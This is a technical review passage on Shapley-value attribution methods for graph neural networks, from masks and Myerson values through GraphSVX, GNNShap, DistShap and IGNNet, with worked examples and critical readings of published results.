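Every mask can produce inputs unlike any the network was trained on. If an atom's features encode its chemical element, a vector of zeros represents no element, and an average vector mixes several. Isolating a node leaves an atom with no bonds, deleting an edge leaves atoms with too few bonds, and an induced subgraph can be a fragment that does not exist as a molecule. Deleting an edge is less disruptive in a citation network, since a paper with one fewer reference is still an ordinary paper.

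Yuan and colleagues set the features of absent nodes to zero and keep the edges, because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) also keep the edges, but replace the features of absent nodes with the average over the graph. They note that GNNs learn specific graph structures and perform poorly on isolated subgraphs. GraphSVX, a regression method for graphs, isolates absent nodes instead.

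The average is a poor baseline when all nodes have the same features. BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset that researchers often use to test explanations, has a vector of ones at every node. Replacing these features with their average changes nothing, so every share would be zero even though the network classifies the graphs by their structure.

### Scoring whole subgraphs

Chemists usually think in groups of atoms, and the highest-scoring single atoms may be scattered over the molecule. SubgraphX, the method of Yuan and colleagues, therefore looks for one connected subgraph with a high Shapley value. It treats the candidate subgraph as a single player and the surrounding nodes as individual players. The search works as follows:

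1. Start from the whole graph and remove one node. If the graph falls apart, keep the largest piece.
2. Repeat until the subgraph is small enough, then estimate its Shapley value. The estimate averages the change in the prediction when the subgraph joins 100 random coalitions of nodes within reach of the GNN's layers.
3. Record the result for every removal on the way, and start again from the whole graph.
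4. After 20 passes, return the small subgraph with the highest value.

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. At each step, it chooses the removal with the highest Q + λ·R·√N/(1 + C). Q is the average result of earlier passes through that removal, and R is the Shapley value of the subgraph left after the removal. C is the number of earlier passes through that removal, N is the number through all removals at that step, and λ controls how much the search explores.

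On 50 molecules averaging 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer, a widely used method that learns a weight for each edge. Removing the atoms SubgraphX selected lowered the predicted probability by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer. Yuan and colleagues also report that limiting the players to nearby nodes made the search 11 times faster. But the version without this limit drew 1,000 coalitions per subgraph instead of 100, which could account for most of the speedup.

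The main objection to SubgraphX is that it returns only one connected subgraph. A nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) can cause mutations, and some molecules have two. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows a case where SubgraphX finds only one of them. SubgraphX also scores each candidate subgraph in a separate game with its own players, so the scores rank subgraphs but do not divide the prediction among them.

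### Crediting only connected players

The economist Roger Myerson proposed a value for games on networks in 1977. It assumes that players can cooperate only if they are connected through members of their coalition. If a coalition falls into separate pieces, its value is the sum of what the pieces are worth on their own:

v_G(S) = Σ_R v(R), where R runs over the connected pieces of S

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of v_G. The value of v with no players must be zero, so an analyst first subtracts the network's output for an empty graph from every value of v. Otherwise the sum in v_G would count that output once for each connected piece.

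Suppose the three features of the running example, 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3, belong to three nodes on the path 2–1–3. Nodes 2 and 3 are worth 6 together in the original game, but they are not neighbours, so without node 1 they are worth 0 + 0 in v_G. All other coalitions keep their values. The 6 units now arise only when all three nodes are present, so each node receives 2 of them. The Myerson values of nodes 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 6, 2 and 2, while the Shapley values are 4, 3 and 3. On the path 1–2–3, where nodes 2 and 3 are neighbours, the Myerson and Shapley values are equal.

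The difference comes from the weights. For an end node such as node 2, the Shapley formula gives weight 1/3 to joining the empty coalition, 1/6 to joining each single node and 1/3 to joining both. When node 2 joins node 3 without node 1, it adds only what it is worth alone. Zhang and colleagues show that this moves the 1/6 weight for joining node 3 to the empty coalition, so the weights become 1/2 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for node 1, 0 for node 3 and 1/3 for both.

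The case for the Myerson value is that the network never has to process a disconnected graph. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, argue that such graphs are absent from training and bias the shares. This argument applies to masks that cut edges, but not to SubgraphX, which keeps every edge. The Myerson value still requires outputs for single atoms and other small fragments, which are as unusual as disconnected graphs.

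Adding up the pieces gives the network's output on the whole induced subgraph if the readout sums the node representations and the output layer is linear, because no messages pass between separate pieces. The Myerson value then equals the Shapley value under the induced-subgraph mask. With other readouts, the sum can differ from anything the network would return. In the path A–B–C, the network with a mean readout returns 1 for the induced subgraph of A and C, but the sum of the pieces is 2. If v is a probability, two pieces with 0.9 each add up to 1.8, which is above the maximum of 1.

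A nonlinear readout can also combine distant parts of a graph directly. For example, the network might predict toxicity only when a molecule has two particular groups at opposite ends. The Myerson value would then give part of the credit to the atoms between them, even if those atoms don't affect the prediction.

### Passing the surplus to neighbours

Myerson showed that his value is the only one for which the shares in each connected piece of the graph add up to what that piece is worth, and deleting an edge changes the shares of its two end nodes by the same amount. In the example, deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 lowers node 1's share from 6 to 4 and node 2's from 2 to 0.

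Zhang and colleagues object to the second property. If an edge joins a well-connected node to one with no other neighbours, they argue, losing the edge should matter more to the latter. GStarX therefore uses a value that Hamiache and Navarro published in 2020, called the HN value. It starts from the surplus that a connected coalition S creates with a neighbouring node j:

v(S with j) − v(S) − v(j)

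Each round adds a small fraction of these surpluses to the value of S, and the value of a disconnected coalition is again the sum of the values of its pieces. The rounds continue until the values stop changing. A node's share is then the value of the coalition containing only that node. Zhang and colleagues compare this to message passing, since both repeatedly collect contributions from neighbours.

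On the path 2–1–3, the surplus of 6 first goes to the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and later rounds move it to single nodes. Node 1 belongs to both pairs, so it receives twice as much as node 2 or node 3.

| Rule | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Myerson value | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| HN value | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

This example does not support the argument against Myerson's property. After the edge between nodes 1 and 2 is removed, the HN values are 4, 0 and 0. The well-connected node loses 3 and the end node loses only 1.5, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues consider natural.

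GStarX selects the nodes with the highest shares, so its explanation can have several pieces. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a score that combines how far the prediction falls without the selected nodes and how little it falls with only those nodes. The score is 0.5 when the prediction doesn't change in either test. Over six datasets, GStarX averaged 0.573 and SubgraphX 0.557, and GStarX scored higher on four. GStarX took 31 seconds per molecule, compared with 76 for SubgraphX.

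For graphs with more than ten nodes, GStarX averages HN values from small sampled subgraphs. These averages may not add up to the prediction for the whole graph. The molecules in the tests had 18 to 34 atoms on average, so most of the molecular results depend on this approximation.

### Interactions between pairs of nodes

The Myerson–Taylor index of Bui and colleagues applies Myerson's restriction to pairs. Each node i receives v({i}), its value alone. Each pair receives a weighted sum of the quantity that the Shapley interaction index averages, computed from v_G over coalitions T of the other nodes. The weight is 2/n divided by the number of ways to choose |T| nodes from n − 1, which makes the node and pair values add up to the total. On the path 2–1–3, node 1 receives 4 and each of the three pairs receives 2. Without the graph restriction, the pair {2, 3} would receive all 6 units of the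 interaction.

The explainer MAGE uses these pair values to choose several connected, non-overlapping groups of nodes with the strongest possible interactions inside them, within a limit on the total number of nodes. It can also look for groups that lower the predicted score.

Bui and colleagues measured how well the selected nodes matched known structures. On molecules that cause mutations, MAGE separated the responsible chemical groups with a perfect score of 1.000, while SubgraphX scored 0.595 and GStarX −0.018. On a text dataset, MAGE used about 2,000 model runs per sentence, compared with 255,000 for SubgraphX. On BA-2Motifs, replacing the Myerson–Taylor index with the version that ignores the graph lowered the overlap score from 0.858 to 0.709. Dropping the requirement that groups of nodes be connected lowered it only to 0.854, so the index accounts for most of the gain.

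MAGE may do less well in practice, because Bui and colleagues gave every method the correct number of nodes and groups whenever they knew it. Matching a known chemical group is also different from explaining the network. In one molecule that Zhang and colleagues examined, keeping only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups preserved the prediction better than keeping the whole groups. GStarX selected those atoms, which would count as a partial failure in a test based on the full groups. This may explain some of the disagreement between the two papers.

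Bui and colleagues acknowledge that their index lets all nodes in a connected piece interact, even if they are outside each other's receptive fields.

### Following messages inside the network

The methods so far need only the GNN's inputs and outputs. *FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first looks inside the network to find which messages matter. A message flow is the message one node sends to a neighbour in a given layer. FSX weakens each flow in turn, records how much the prediction changes, and keeps the 20% of flows with the largest changes. The nodes at the ends of these flows become the players.

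FSX then averages marginal contributions over 100 random joining orders, but changes the Shapley value in two ways. It multiplies each coalition's prediction by a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the importance of the flows inside the coalition. It also gives more weight to contributions that complete coalitions with important flows. Each node has its own set of weights, so the shares generally do not add up to the prediction, and the uniqueness theorems do not apply.

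Feng and colleagues report that FSX explained a three-layer GNN more faithfully than four other methods, and in substantially less time, on two molecular and two text datasets. They did not compare it with SubgraphX, GStarX or MAGE. To find important flows, the algorithm runs the network once for every edge and layer, although the abstract describes this search as a single pass. For the three-layer GNN, a molecule with 26 bonds needs at least 78 runs, which is still few compared with SubgraphX.

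Weakening one flow at a time can miss messages that substitute for one another. If two neighbours send the same information and either message is enough, weakening one may leave the prediction unchanged, so both could be excluded as players before the game begins.

### Rings as players

Some networks represent larger structures directly. In a topological neural network for molecules, atoms, bonds and rings are all cells that have their own features and exchange messages. *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) makes every cell a player. Its mask sets an absent cell's features to zero, removes the cell's connections and leaves it out of the readout. A ring can therefore stay present when one of its atoms is absent.

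TopoSHAP explains predictions in two ways. One estimates Shapley values from random orders in which players join. The other starts with all cells and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the prediction least, without computing Shapley values. Papillon and Miolane first tested both on ordinary GNNs, with atoms as players. The table gives the overlap between the selected atoms and the annotated chemical group, where 1 is a perfect match.

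| Dataset | TopoSHAP, Shapley values | TopoSHAP, removal | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 0.859 | 0.969 | 0.796 |
| Fluoride carbonyl | 0.507 | 0.340 | 0.439 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.344 |
| Alkane carbonyl | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.296 |

The headline speed-up of 64 to 112 times over SubgraphX is for the removal method, which took less than a second per molecule. Computing the Shapley values took 3 to 4 seconds, compared with 21 to 52 for SubgraphX.

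When rings are players, a mask can remove an atom but leave information about it in the ring, because a ring's features are usually the sum of its atoms' features. Papillon and Miolane instead gave all bonds and rings the same constant features and retrained the networks. On benzene, the overlap for the removal method rose from 0.509 to 0.725, and the network's accuracy rose slightly.

In a second game, the players are parts of the network, such as the module that passes messages from bonds to atoms, and v(S) is the accuracy with only the modules in S active. The main tests use 11 modules, so all 2,048 coalitions can be evaluated. In a separate test with six modules, Papillon and Miolane also trained a new network for each of the 64 coalitions. The resulting shares correlated only weakly (0.32) with those from a single trained network. Shares from a single trained network describe what that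 network relies on, which can differ from what a new network would need.

### Matching the choice to the question

A chemist may ask which part of a molecule led a GNN to make the graph prediction that the molecule causes mutations. If the chemist can list the functional groups in advance, it is simplest to make each group a player and compute exact Shapley values. The baseline mask keeps the molecule intact. If the groups are unknown, SubgraphX can find one group and MAGE can find several. If the network has separate features for rings, TopoSHAP can show whether it uses them.

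In a citation network, the analyst usually wants to know why the GNN assigned a paper to a subject, and leaves that paper unmasked. To find out which surrounding papers' content mattered, the analyst can make those papers the players and replace the features of absent ones with a baseline. A survey that cites many relevant papers but has uninformative text will then receive little credit. To find out which citations mattered, the analyst should make the edges the players, and the survey's links will then receive credit for the papers they lead to.

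Suppose a bank's GNN flags an account in a transaction network, where accounts are nodes and payments are edges. If an investigator suspects the account's own profile, its features can be the players while the rest of the graph stays fixed. If the investigator suspects particular payments, those payments should be the players. Deleting a payment measures the effect of the connection, while replacing its amount with a typical one measures the effect of the amount. When money passes through an intermediary account, a baseline mask can give that account almost no credit if its own features are ordinary. Isolating absent accounts, or using the Myerson value, gives it credit for connecting the others.

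## Estimating node, edge and feature contributions by regression

Once an analyst has chosen the players and the mask, KernelSHAP's weighted regression can estimate the shares in a GNN's game as in any other. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) was the first full adaptation of KernelSHAP to GNNs. It divides a node prediction among the target node's features and the nodes around it. Later methods use the edges as players, and they run on graphics processors (GPUs) because a single prediction can depend on thousands of edges.

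### GraphSVX step by step

1. List the nodes in the target's receptive field and those of the target's features that differ clearly from the dataset mean.
2. Draw a coalition of these nodes and features.
3. Replace the target's absent features with their means, and isolate the absent nodes by deleting their edges.
4. If a present node has lost every route to the target, restore one shortest path between them.
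5. Run the GNN and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then fit a linear function to the scores with Shapley kernel weights.

The target node stays present. The only features treated as players are its own, and the other nodes keep their features, so no information is counted both as part of a node and as a feature. When explaining a graph prediction, GraphSVX assigns shares to either the nodes or the features, not both.

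Step 1 makes the game much smaller. A feature equal to its mean would receive a share of zero anyway. When Duval and Malliaros left the discarded players in, the discarded features received 5% of the amount to divide on average, and the discarded nodes received 8%. Nodes out of reach cannot send messages to the target, so their true shares should be close to zero. Most of that 8% is probably estimation error.

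Step 4 changes the cooperative game's value function. On the path A–B–C from the four-mask example, isolating B also cuts C off from A. GraphSVX restores the path through B but neutralises B's own features. The paper's main text sets them to mean values, while its pseudocode replaces them with the target's features. The table compares both versions with plain isolation, assuming a dataset mean of 0.

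| Present besides A | Isolation only | Path restored, B at the mean | Path restored, B copies A |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shares of B and C | 3.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 |

Restoring the path moves credit from the connecting node to the distant one, and C even ranks above B when A's features are copied. The repair raised GraphSVX's accuracy by an average of 19% on two synthetic datasets where distant nodes matter. It made no difference on two others, where most relevant nodes are direct neighbours of the target.

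### The kernel and the assumptions in the proof

Duval and Malliaros write their coalition weights as

k(S) = (n − 1) / [ n · |S| · C(n−1,|S|) ]

This is the ordinary Shapley kernel, since n·C(n−1,|S|) equals (n − |S|)·C(n,|S|). Here n must be the number of players, but the paper sometimes also counts the target node, which is not a player.

The proof uses the same matrix argument as for tabular data, so with all coalitions the regression returns the exact Shapley values of whatever game the mask defines. Duval and Malliaros also assume independent features and a linear model, to simplify the calculation of v(S), not to prove this result. They define v(S) by the conditional rule, as the average prediction given the present features, but calculate a single prediction with the absent features at their means. Independence lets them ignore how the absent features depend on the present ones, and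 linearity lets them replace the average output with the output at the average input.

GNNs are not linear, so their average output can differ from their output at the average input. For example, if a network's output is max(0, x − 0.5) and x is 0 or 1 equally often, the average output is 0.25, but the output at the average input is 0. GraphSVX's shares are then still Shapley values, but of the baseline game rather than the conditional one.

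### Sampling features and nodes separately

Ten features and ten nodes form 1,048,576 joint coalitions. GraphSVX avoids most of them by sampling only coalitions of features with no nodes present and coalitions of nodes with all features present, which leaves 1,024 of each kind. Duval and Malliaros justify this shortcut with an additional axiom, relative efficiency, which requires the feature shares to add up to what the features produce without any nodes, and the node shares to add up to the rest.

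The shortcut gives a different answer when features and nodes interact. Suppose one feature and one node produce 10 together and nothing separately:

| Present | v(S) |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| feature | 0 |
| node | 0 |
| both | 10 |

The node and the feature are symmetric players in this game, and the joint Shapley value gives each of them 5. GraphSVX's version instead gives the feature 0, the amount it adds to an empty coalition, and the node 10, the amount it adds after the feature has joined.

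In effect, the shortcut averages only over joining orders in which every feature comes before every node. If x1 and x2 in the running example, 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3, were features of the target and x3 were a neighbouring node, the shares would be 4, 0 and 6 instead of 4, 3 and 3. Drawing more coalitions does not correct this, because the sample never includes the node without the features. Such interactions are common in GNNs because the network combines a node's own features with the messages it receives.

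Duval and Malliaros report that separate sampling gives identical explanations with fewer samples. Their own comparison does not support this in general. It measures how often the top-ranked nodes belong to the pattern that determines the label:

| Sampling method | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, GraphSVX default | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
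| Joint, small and large coalitions first | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Joint, nearly all coalitions | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

A high score here means that the ranking matches the planted pattern, not necessarily that the Shapley values are estimated accurately. The version that came closest to using every coalition should have the most accurate Shapley values, but it scored lowest on three of the four datasets in this table and well below the default on all of them. On Tree-Cycles, the default's accuracy rose from 0.83 with 500 samples to 0.95 with 1,500, then fell to 0.88 with 3,000.

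### How GraphSVX performed

In the synthetic datasets, each label depends on a small motif attached to a larger graph. BA-Shapes, for example, attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes, and a node's label is its position in the house. The explanation for a node in a house should therefore select the other nodes of that house. Duval and Malliaros trained a three-layer GNN on each dataset and compared GraphSVX with three other explainers:

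- GNNExplainer, which learns a weight for each edge
- PGExplainer, which trains a second network to score edges
- PGM-Explainer, which fits a probabilistic model to the predictions on randomly altered graphs

GraphSVX was the most accurate method on five of six tasks. The exception was MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The expected explanation for MUTAG is an NO2 or NH2 group. Duval and Malliaros attribute the exception to the bond-based ground truth, which favours methods that score edges.

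On BA-Community, the motif nodes received only 20% of the amount to divide, compared with 85% on the two tree datasets. Labels in BA-Community also depend on node features and links to other motifs. A test that counts only motif nodes therefore ignores most of the explanation.

Duval and Malliaros used two real citation networks, Cora (2,708 papers) and PubMed (19,717), for which the correct explanations are unknown. They added 20% random features or nodes, retrained the models, and counted how many of these additions ranked among the most important players in 50 explanations. For noisy features, GraphSVX's count was close to zero and generally lower than those of GNNExplainer, SHAP, LIME and a graph version of LIME. GraphSVX also selected almost no noisy nodes, but GNNExplainer did nearly as well.

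This test assumes that the retrained networks do not use the noisy nodes. In a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, the noisy nodes had an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for real ones. Adding noisy nodes to PubMed also lowered the test accuracy of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a simpler, widely used type, from 0.88 to 0.77. Both results suggest that the networks used the noisy nodes to some extent, so a correct explanation should sometimes include them.

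GraphSVX took 2 to 8 seconds per node on the synthetic datasets, with 400 to 1,500 samples. This is similar to GNNExplainer's 7 seconds, but these graphs are small.

### GNNShap

*GNNShap* (Akkas and Azad, 2024) treats edges as the players and runs most of the calculation on a GPU. It removes absent edges from the graph, and all nodes keep their features. *Scalable GNN Explanation with Shapley Values* (Azad, 2026) gives an example with three edges. Edge 1 raises the target's score by 0.12 on its own, by 0.17 when added to edge 2, by 0.09 when added to edge 3, and by 0.11 when added to both. Weighting these increases by the usual 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives edge 1 a share of 0.12. For 32 edges, an exact answer would take about 4 billion model runs, while GNNShap uses about 20,000.

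GNNShap treats each link as two directed edges and first discards every edge whose messages cannot reach the target. On the path A–B–C with two layers, the edges B→A, A→B and C→B can affect A. The edge B→C cannot, because a message along it would need two more steps to reach A, making three in total. In the adding-up GNN from the mask example, the three remaining edges have Shapley values of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. This pruning reduced the average number of players from 124 to 46 on Cora, and from 7,374 to 948 on a network of Facebook pages.

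GNNShap draws coalition sizes in the same proportions as KernelSHAP and pairs each coalition with its complement. GraphSVX instead concentrates on very small and very large coalitions and adds some random ones. GNNShap allows repeated draws because checking for duplicates takes time and gave no clear benefit when there were enough samples.

GNNShap reduces the time spent on model runs in two further ways. It skips coalitions that contain no edge leading directly into the target, because no message can arrive and the output is the same as with no edges. These made up 23% to 29% of the total. It then combines many of the remaining subgraphs into one large graph of unconnected pieces, which the GNN processes all at once. Batching made the predictions 12 to 104 times faster.

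Akkas and Azad explained 100 predictions of a two-layer GCN on each of six datasets. They measured how much the predicted probability changed after they removed the ten highest-ranked edges, where a large change is good, and the 30% lowest-ranked edges, where a small change is good. These are the results on Cora:

| Method | Change without top 10 edges | Change without lowest 30% | Seconds for 100 nodes |
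|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.032 | 0.030 | 96 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.133 | 0.025 | 734 |
| GraphSVX | 0.178 | 0.074 | 908 |
| GraphSVX sampling in GNNShap's code | 0.200 | 0.062 | 24 |
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 0.206 | 0.009 | 7 |

GraphSVX was at a disadvantage because it used only 1,000 samples and scores nodes, so each edge's score had to be the average of its two end nodes' scores. The fourth row is a better comparison, since it uses edges as players and 10,000 samples. GraphSVX's way of sampling found the most important edges almost as well as GNNShap's but was much worse at finding the least important ones. Medium-sized coalitions therefore seem to matter mainly for the lower part of the ranking.

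GNNShap had the best result for the lowest-ranked edges on all six datasets. For the top ten, it was best on five, and GraphSVX was slightly better on PubMed. With 10,000 samples, GNNShap was 72 to 245 times faster than GraphSVX. Increasing the samples to 50,000 hardly changed the scores.

Akkas and Azad acknowledge that their sampling comes with no guarantee for the computed values. The formula they print for the regression also lacks the constraint on the total:

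φ = (MᵀWM)⁻¹ · MᵀWy

Here M contains the sampled coalitions as rows of zeros and ones, W their weights, and y the predictions. In the running example, this unconstrained fit leaves 3.6 of the 10 units unassigned but doesn't change the ranking. Dividing the full prediction requires the constraint.

The number of samples needed becomes a problem for well-connected nodes. In a test on Reddit posts, the explained nodes had 7,238 edges on average. With paired sampling, determining that many shares takes at least 14,474 coalitions, so 10,000 are not enough. Even so, removing GNNShap's top ten edges changed the prediction by 0.061, compared with 0.003 for GNNExplainer. GNNShap can evidently find a few influential edges with too few samples to determine every edge's share.

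### DistShap

*DistShap* (Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad, 2025) proposes spreading the same calculation over many GPUs. The published version is titled *Scalable GNN Explanations with Distributed Shapley Values* (2026).

Each GPU receives a copy of the part of the graph that can affect the target, draws its own coalitions and runs the GNN on them. The GPUs don't need to communicate up to this point. A coalition and its complement always go to the same GPU. Together they contain every edge exactly once, so all GPUs process the same number of edges.

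The regression is harder to divide among GPUs, because every coalition affects every share. Adding up the matrix MᵀWM across GPUs would mean exchanging n² numbers, or 10 billion for 100,000 edges. DistShap instead uses a conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate of the shares in rounds. In each round, every GPU multiplies its own rows of M by the current search direction, and the GPUs exchange one number per edge and a single total. Communication took about 2% of the time spent on the regression.

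Akkas and colleagues explained 50 predictions per dataset. On the three smaller datasets, DistShap with eight GPUs was about as accurate as GNNShap and six to seven times faster than GNNShap on one GPU. On the three larger datasets, GNNShap and GraphSVX ran out of memory, while DistShap took 106 to 171 seconds for the 50 predictions with 128 GPUs. On Reddit, removing the 30 edges DistShap ranked highest changed the prediction by 0.202, compared with 0.085 for GNNExplainer, the best of the other methods that could run.

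DistShap ran 11 to 13.5 times faster on 128 GPUs than on 8, while perfect scaling would make it 16 times faster. The total computation is still large. For Reddit, 171 seconds on 128 GPUs amounts to about seven minutes of GPU time per explained node.

DistShap's abstract describes it as the first method to scale to GNN models with millions of edges. The full graphs have up to 124 million edges, but the nodes explained on the large datasets had neighbourhoods of only 50,000 to 100,000 edges. The largest neighbourhood in Reddit has 37.8 million edges. The graph data for that neighbourhood fit on one GPU, but the 600,000 coalitions used in the tests are too few to determine 37.8 million shares. Storing these coalitions would also take about 177 gigabytes per GPU at one byte per entry, more than twice the memory of the GPUs in the tests.

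Akkas and colleagues increased the number of samples until the effect of removing the top edges levelled off. This happened at about 60,000 samples on the smaller graph they show and 600,000 on the larger ones. With 100,000 edges, 600,000 samples amount to six coalitions per edge, whereas 100 per player is a reasonable start for tabular data. The plateau suggests that the top of the ranking is stable, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the other shares.

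### Removing edges by Shapley score

If the scores identify edges that the GNN does not need, removing those edges should not reduce its accuracy. Akkas and Azad tested this in *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (Akkas, 2025). They ran GNNShap on every node, averaged each edge's shares over all the nodes whose predictions use it, and deleted the edges with the lowest averages without retraining the network. Azad's slides list another paper by the two, *Explainable Graph Sparsification with Shapley Values*, at the ACM Web Conference 2026.

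Removing 80% of the edges lowered accuracy by less than 2% for both a GCN and a GAT on Cora, and for the GCN on PubMed. The GAT kept its full accuracy with 80% of the edges removed on PubMed and 55% removed on Coauthor-CS, a network of computer scientists. GNNShap usually preserved accuracy better than the other explainers when many edges were removed. With the GCN on CiteSeer, another citation network, all explainers did about equally well.

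The sign of the shares matters. A negative share means the edge lowers the score of the predicted class, so removing it makes the network more confident. When Akkas and Azad ranked edges by absolute value, which keeps strongly negative edges, accuracy fell considerably. GNNShap's explanations, however, do rank edges by absolute value, because an edge that lowers the score also helps explain the prediction.

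The results are good evidence that the averaged scores separate useful edges from dispensable ones, but they make a weaker case for deleting edges to speed up predictions. GNNShap scores edges by how much they support the classes that the network already predicts, including those of the test nodes, so deleting the lowest-scoring edges tends to preserve these predictions. By the time the edges are scored, the user already has a prediction for every node. With 10,000 samples for each of Cora's 2,708 nodes, the scoring would also take about 27 million model runs on small subgraphs. The faster predictions are therefore useful only if the network will run on the same graph many times, for example with updated features.

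Computation also falls by a smaller percentage than the number of edges. Removing 80% of Cora's edges lowered the GCN's message-passing operations by 64%, from 305,000 to 110,000, because each node still processes its own representation.

Akkas and Azad also compared GNNShap with methods that learn during training which edges to keep, and found that GNNShap lost less accuracy. One of these methods learns only from the labelled training nodes (140 in Cora), while GNNShap uses the network's predictions for every node. GNNShap's advantage may therefore come partly from having more information. Akkas and Azad warn that the scores can mislead if the network's predictions are poor.

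### Explaining one node's prediction

Suppose an analyst wants to know which citations led a two-layer GNN to assign a paper to a subject.

1. Choose the output. This is usually the predicted class's score before the softmax, or its probability afterwards. Switch off dropout, which would otherwise make repeated runs differ.
2. Choose the players. For citations, these are the directed edges whose messages can reach the target within two layers. If the target's own features are also players, sample them jointly with the edges or nodes.
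3. Choose the mask. Deleting absent edges measures the effect of the connections. If the method restores paths, record which feature values it gives the nodes on them.
4. Run the GNN with all players and with none to get the total to divide.
5. Choose the number of coalitions. The usual start of 100 per player means 4,600 for a typical Cora paper with 46 edges.
6. Draw the coalitions in complementary pairs and run them in batches. Choose a batch size that fits in the GPU's memory.
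7. Fit the regression as in KernelSHAP, with the constraint on the total.
8. Repeat steps 6 and 7 with a different random seed and compare the signed shares.

A node with 5,000 edges would need 500,000 coalitions at this rate. If that is too many, the analyst can group the edges, for example by neighbour, or report only the few edges that rank highest with every seed.

Several signs indicate that the sample is too small:

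- There are fewer than 2(n − 1) coalitions for n players.
- The top ten edges change with the seed, or an edge with a large share changes sign.
- A dummy player receives a noticeable share. The analyst can add a column to the regression for a player that changes nothing in the graph. Its true share is zero, so its estimate gives a rough idea of the noise.
- The shares keep shifting as the number of coalitions doubles, even if removing the top edges has the same effect as before.

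The constraint makes the estimated contributions add up to the correct total no matter how few coalitions the analyst samples, so a correct total does not show that the sample is large enough.

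## Graph networks built to show each feature's contribution

The regression methods for GNNs explain a network after training. Some researchers have instead built graph networks that return a score for each feature along with the prediction, so the user does not have to sample coalitions. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Alkhatib, Ennadir and colleagues, 2023, presented at ECAI 2024) describes one such network, IGNNet, for ordinary tables.

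### IGNNet step by step

1. Scale every feature to the range from 0 to 1, and turn each category into a yes-or-no feature of its own.
2. Create one node per feature. A first layer expands the feature's value into a representation of 64 numbers.
3. Connect two features if their correlation in the training data is at least 0.2 in absolute size, and use the correlation as the edge's weight. If no pair reaches 0.2, lower the cutoff to 0.05.
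4. Run six layers of message passing. Each node also has a self-loop, an edge to itself, which supplies 70% to 90% of the weighted sum on average.
5. Reduce each node's representation to a single number g_i between 0 and 1.
6. Multiply each g_i by a learned weight w_i, add up the results and a bias term, and apply a link function to get the prediction.

All rows share the same edges, and only the values at the nodes differ. The score of feature i is w_i·g_i. For one person in the census data, the network predicted a 49.5% probability of an income above $50,000, and a capital gain of $2,885 had the largest score in absolute value, −3.67. When Alkhatib and colleagues raised the gain to $6,000, its score rose to −0.82 and the probability rose to 94.4%. The rise in this score accounts for almost all of the change in the log odds.

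### Agreement with Shapley values

Alkhatib and colleagues compared IGNNet's scores with Shapley values by running KernelSHAP on 500 randomly chosen test rows from each of 35 datasets. The datasets had 5 to 500 features and covered subjects such as house-loan applications, particle physics and software defects. After each round of sampling, they measured the cosine similarity and rank correlation between the KernelSHAP estimates and the scores. The estimates generally moved closer to the scores as KernelSHAP took more samples, and they conclude that the scores align with the true Shapley values. They plot the results as curves but give no summary figures for the final agreement.

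A rising curve is weak evidence that IGNNet's scores match the Shapley values, because reducing the sampling noise in KernelSHAP's estimates makes them more similar to any scores that resemble the Shapley values. Suppose IGNNet's scores had a cosine similarity of only 0.7 to the true values. KernelSHAP estimates with noise as large as the values themselves would have a similarity of about 0.5 to the scores, and this would rise to 0.7 as the noise disappeared. The level where the curve flattens is therefore more informative than the fact that it rises.

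The scores are also not measured against a baseline. Because g_i is always positive, a feature with a nonzero weight has a nonzero score even when its value equals the baseline used for Shapley values, where its Shapley value would be zero.

### Accuracy compared with tree ensembles

With default settings for every method, IGNNet had a higher AUC than XGBoost on 18 of the 35 datasets and a lower one on 14. Compared with random forests, its AUC was higher on 22 datasets and lower on 12. None of the pairwise differences in average rank was statistically significant. The table also includes an opaque version of IGNNet, which replaces the sum of scores with an ordinary network that combines all the node representations.

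| Dataset | IGNNet | Opaque version | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.907 | 0.931 |
| Electricity prices | 0.901 | 0.929 | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| Theorem proving | 0.776 | 0.808 | 0.854 | 0.858 |
| Madelon | 0.906 | 0.718 | 0.790 | 0.891 |
| PC2 | 0.881 | 0.815 | 0.550 | 0.739 |

The opaque version ranked first overall, just ahead of IGNNet. Adding up one score per node therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on average, but it accounts for part of the gap between IGNNet and XGBoost on the electricity and theorem-proving data.

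### The successor for mixed data

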